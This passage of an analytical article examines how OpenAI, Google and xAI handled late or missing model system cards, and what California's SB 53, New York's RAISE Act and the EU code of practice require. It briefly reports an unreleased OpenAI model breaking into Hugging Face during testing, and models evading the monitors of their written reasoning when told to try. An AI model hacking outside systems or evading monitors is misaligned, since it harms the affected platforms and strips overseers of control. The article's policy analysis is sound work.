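Stein-Perlman was less troubled by the delay than by how OpenAI handled it, and wrote that it would probably have been fine if the company had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan. Instead, OpenAI took credit for following the framework and ignored the parts it had not carried out. OpenAI could answer that it had no schedule to be behind, and that it had openly acknowledged the card was missing by calling it "forthcoming" in both May and July. That is a fair answer for the card but not for the scorecard, because OpenAI's late-July addition to the launch page took credit for updating "scorecards for our models" without giving any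 of the four ratings it had promised.

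## Later models with late or missing system cards, and the laws on timing

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) each released an important model without a system card, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. A developer that does this may accept that a card is due and publish it late. It may call the release limited or experimental, which implies that the card is not due yet, or say that the model is not a frontier model and needs no card. It may also publish no card and give no reason, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023.

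The table places four models from 2025 in these groups and adds some whose cards came promptly.

| Model | Release | Card | Publication lag | Case | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Late | None known |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks | Called experimental | Early version, not a general release |
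| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | Declared not frontier | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Late | None known |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None | Prompt | – |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | Same month | Prompt | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | With the model | None | Prompt | – |
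| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None | Prompt | – |

All the lags are much shorter than GPT-4o's 87 days. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, is the closest parallel, since OpenAI again sold a product before publishing its safety report. The newsletter Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI called deep research a frontier model in that report, so the company could not have argued that no card was due. At first only subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month plan could use the tool. Anyone willing to pay could subscribe, though OpenAI might have called this a limited release. The card appeared on the day OpenAI opened the tool to cheaper plans.

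Google used that kind of argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it first released as "experimental". By mid-April, Obsolete wrote, many people considered it the most capable model available, and Fortune had reported that the missing report violated Google's voluntary commitments. The label is a weak excuse, because within days Google was offering the model to free users of its Gemini app. Google later published a model card but held back the fuller account. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, promised a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series was "generally available", and Google decides when that is.

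The table lists Grok 4's card as late, but for six weeks nobody outside xAI could have known that the card would be published. A reader on 19 August would have counted Grok 4 as a model with no card. A card that critics call missing may therefore turn out to be late, but they are right that users lack the information in the meantime.

### Cards that came on time

Prompt publication is common, and OpenAI warned the public about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the rating, the first Critical OpenAI had given any model. OpenAI released Astra two days later. The public thus had 27 days' warning of Astra's most worrying rating, whereas it learned of GPT-4o's only Medium rating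 87 days after it could first use that model.

The list of safety publications on OpenAI's website (2026) dates the safety overview for Astra to 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to try.

Google also began to disclose more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that it includes more essential information than earlier cards. In the same month, Google published a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

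Free Systems' *Model Cards* indexes 28 cards from nine developers. It lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash under September 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.6 under August, so all four companies were still producing cards in late 2026. But the index gives only months, so it does not show whether each card came out with its model. It is also of little use for finding missing cards, because Free Systems built it from the cards that exist.

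Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May, so a complaint in July 2026 that Google had no comparable report for Gemini 3.5 was wrong about the model it had released. Google had not yet released the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, so there was no launch for a card to accompany. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* described Pro as still not publicly available and months behind schedule.

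The complaint is stronger if the emphasis is on "comparable". The Flash card is seven pages long and refers readers to the card for an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, for the training data, known limitations and safety policies. Google based most of its assessment of severe risks on tests of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It argued that Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in these areas, so it was unlikely to reach any of the company's danger thresholds. The exception was cybersecurity, where Google ran extra tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert level. It found Flash below the threshold.

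Google used the same reasoning in its 26 August card for the Gemini 3.5 audio models (Google DeepMind, 2026). This is a sensible way to save effort if the comparison is sound, and Google at least lets readers see the comparison by publishing a card for each model.

A card published on time can still lack detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90 percent covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the categories most critical to safety.

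### How much depends on the word "frontier"

OpenAI told TechCrunch, in a reply that Obsolete quoted, that it did not write a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". The next day, 15 April 2025, it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for GPT-4o, deep research and four other releases.

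Those two examples undermine the promise. Either "with" the release can include a report published 87 days after GPT-4o, in which case the promise sets no real deadline, or it means at the same time, in which case OpenAI was wrong about its own record.

The framework itself is vaguer than the announcement. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company uses different words for what it will test and what it will publish:

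| | Which releases | When |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Any with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address, including every frontier model released outside the company | Before deployment |
| Publication | "Major deployments" | No deadline |

OpenAI does not define "frontier model" or "major deployments", though it gives o1 and o3, two of its reasoning models, as examples of frontier models. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model. Under the framework, a public report should include the scope of the testing, the results in each tracked category, and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. For a model rated High or above, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. The 2025 text is clearer than the 2023 text about what a report should contain, but no clearer about when it should be published.

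OpenAI had a reasonable case for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. The company had already tested and released stronger reasoning models, and a weaker model is less likely to create a new catastrophic risk. Writing a full card for every minor update would also take time from the models that need it most.

But OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as a significant improvement on GPT-4o in coding and following instructions, and coding ability is relevant to cybersecurity. The framework also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A developer has to test an update to find out whether it meets that description, and outsiders can't check the result unless the developer publishes something. A short note comparing GPT-4.1 with a stronger model, as Google later did for Gemini 3.5 Flash, would have answered most of the objection with little work.

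In August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision of its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded the framework no longer fit the systems it was building. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model.

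A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The report must cover basic information such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets or material that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

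Under SB 53, a late or missing card is unlawful if the model is above the law's computing-power threshold. Calling a release "experimental" probably does not exempt it, because deployment means making a model available to any third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company would struggle to claim that exception for a model in a free consumer app. It also could not avoid the requirement by declaring that a model above the threshold is not frontier.

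SB 53 still leaves developers some discretion over updates, because each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. A company could also train a small but capable model that stays below the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and the state could use these reviews to close these gaps.

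New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups the three states' laws together as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to bring it closer to California's law, so it probably also requires a public report by a model's release. The act does not take effect until January 2027, so none of the lags in the table could have violated it.

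The European Union gives regulators more information than the public. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A company that signs the code must give the European AI Office a detailed model report by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim report on time. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a company could meet the deadline without having published anything.

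### Would GPT-4o's delay be unlawful today?

SB 53 did not exist in 2024, so OpenAI cannot have broken it by publishing GPT-4o's system card late. But suppose a company released the same model today and also took 87 days to publish the card.

On the deadline alone, OpenAI would be in breach. The report would be due on the day of release, with no grace period. The unfinished voice features would not excuse the delay, because the public could already use the model for text. If the voice mode counted as a substantial modification, it would also need a report by its own release, and OpenAI published its card nine days after that release.

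SB 53 would probably not have required a report on GPT-4o, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o. Outside estimates for the original GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-4o would have needed roughly five times as much to reach the threshold. That seems unlikely for a model that OpenAI described as "GPT-4 level". If GPT-4o was below the threshold, a delay of 87 days, or of several years, would be lawful under SB 53. The same estimate suggests that GPT-4o would be above the European threshold. The EU code would then have required a report to regulators within weeks, but not necessarily to the public.

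Even if GPT-4o had been above California's threshold, SB 53 requires only "summaries" of the risk assessments and their results. OpenAI could have argued that it gave a summary in May, when it said in one sentence that GPT-4o did not score above Medium in any category. That sentence seems insufficient because it gave no result for any particular risk, but the law sets no minimum length and does not require a rating for each category.

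SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than OpenAI did in 2023. Its definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. It does not include political persuasion. OpenAI could therefore have complied with SB 53 without disclosing GPT-4o's persuasion rating, the only one of the four above Low.

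A large developer that fails to publish a required report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and a public finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt it more.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The best-known complaints under SB 53 come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and concern what OpenAI did and disclosed rather than the timing. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so breaking a commitment in one can now violate the law.

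The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards its framework required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

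The 2025 framework partly supports both sides. Its requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity include safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for large-scale internal use, and they don't mention long-range autonomy. But the framework describes the risk that these safeguards address as hacking ability "in conjunction with" such autonomy. The list of requirements favours the Midas Project. OpenAI's reading is possible, but it would have been more convincing had the company corrected the framework before releasing the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so its defence depends on indirect evidence.

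By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the new allegations concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published on 28 May to meet its legal duties. The framework named four categories of risk (cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and set out three risk tiers for each except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI called its approach exploratory. OpenAI had not published tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, pointed to its system cards and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

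The omission matters little for cybersecurity. Tier 3's description is almost identical to that of a Critical rating in the Preparedness Framework, so readers can translate Astra's rating themselves. They cannot do this for loss of control, because the older framework has only related categories, such as self-improvement. The complaint is therefore most serious for loss of control, which the Midas Project emphasized.

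OpenAI has some defense, since it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. However, it also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 requires a summary of the result by the day of release, whether or not OpenAI expresses it as a tier.

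Neither complaint had led to a known penalty when Fortune reported it. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI urged the state in August 2026 to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed.
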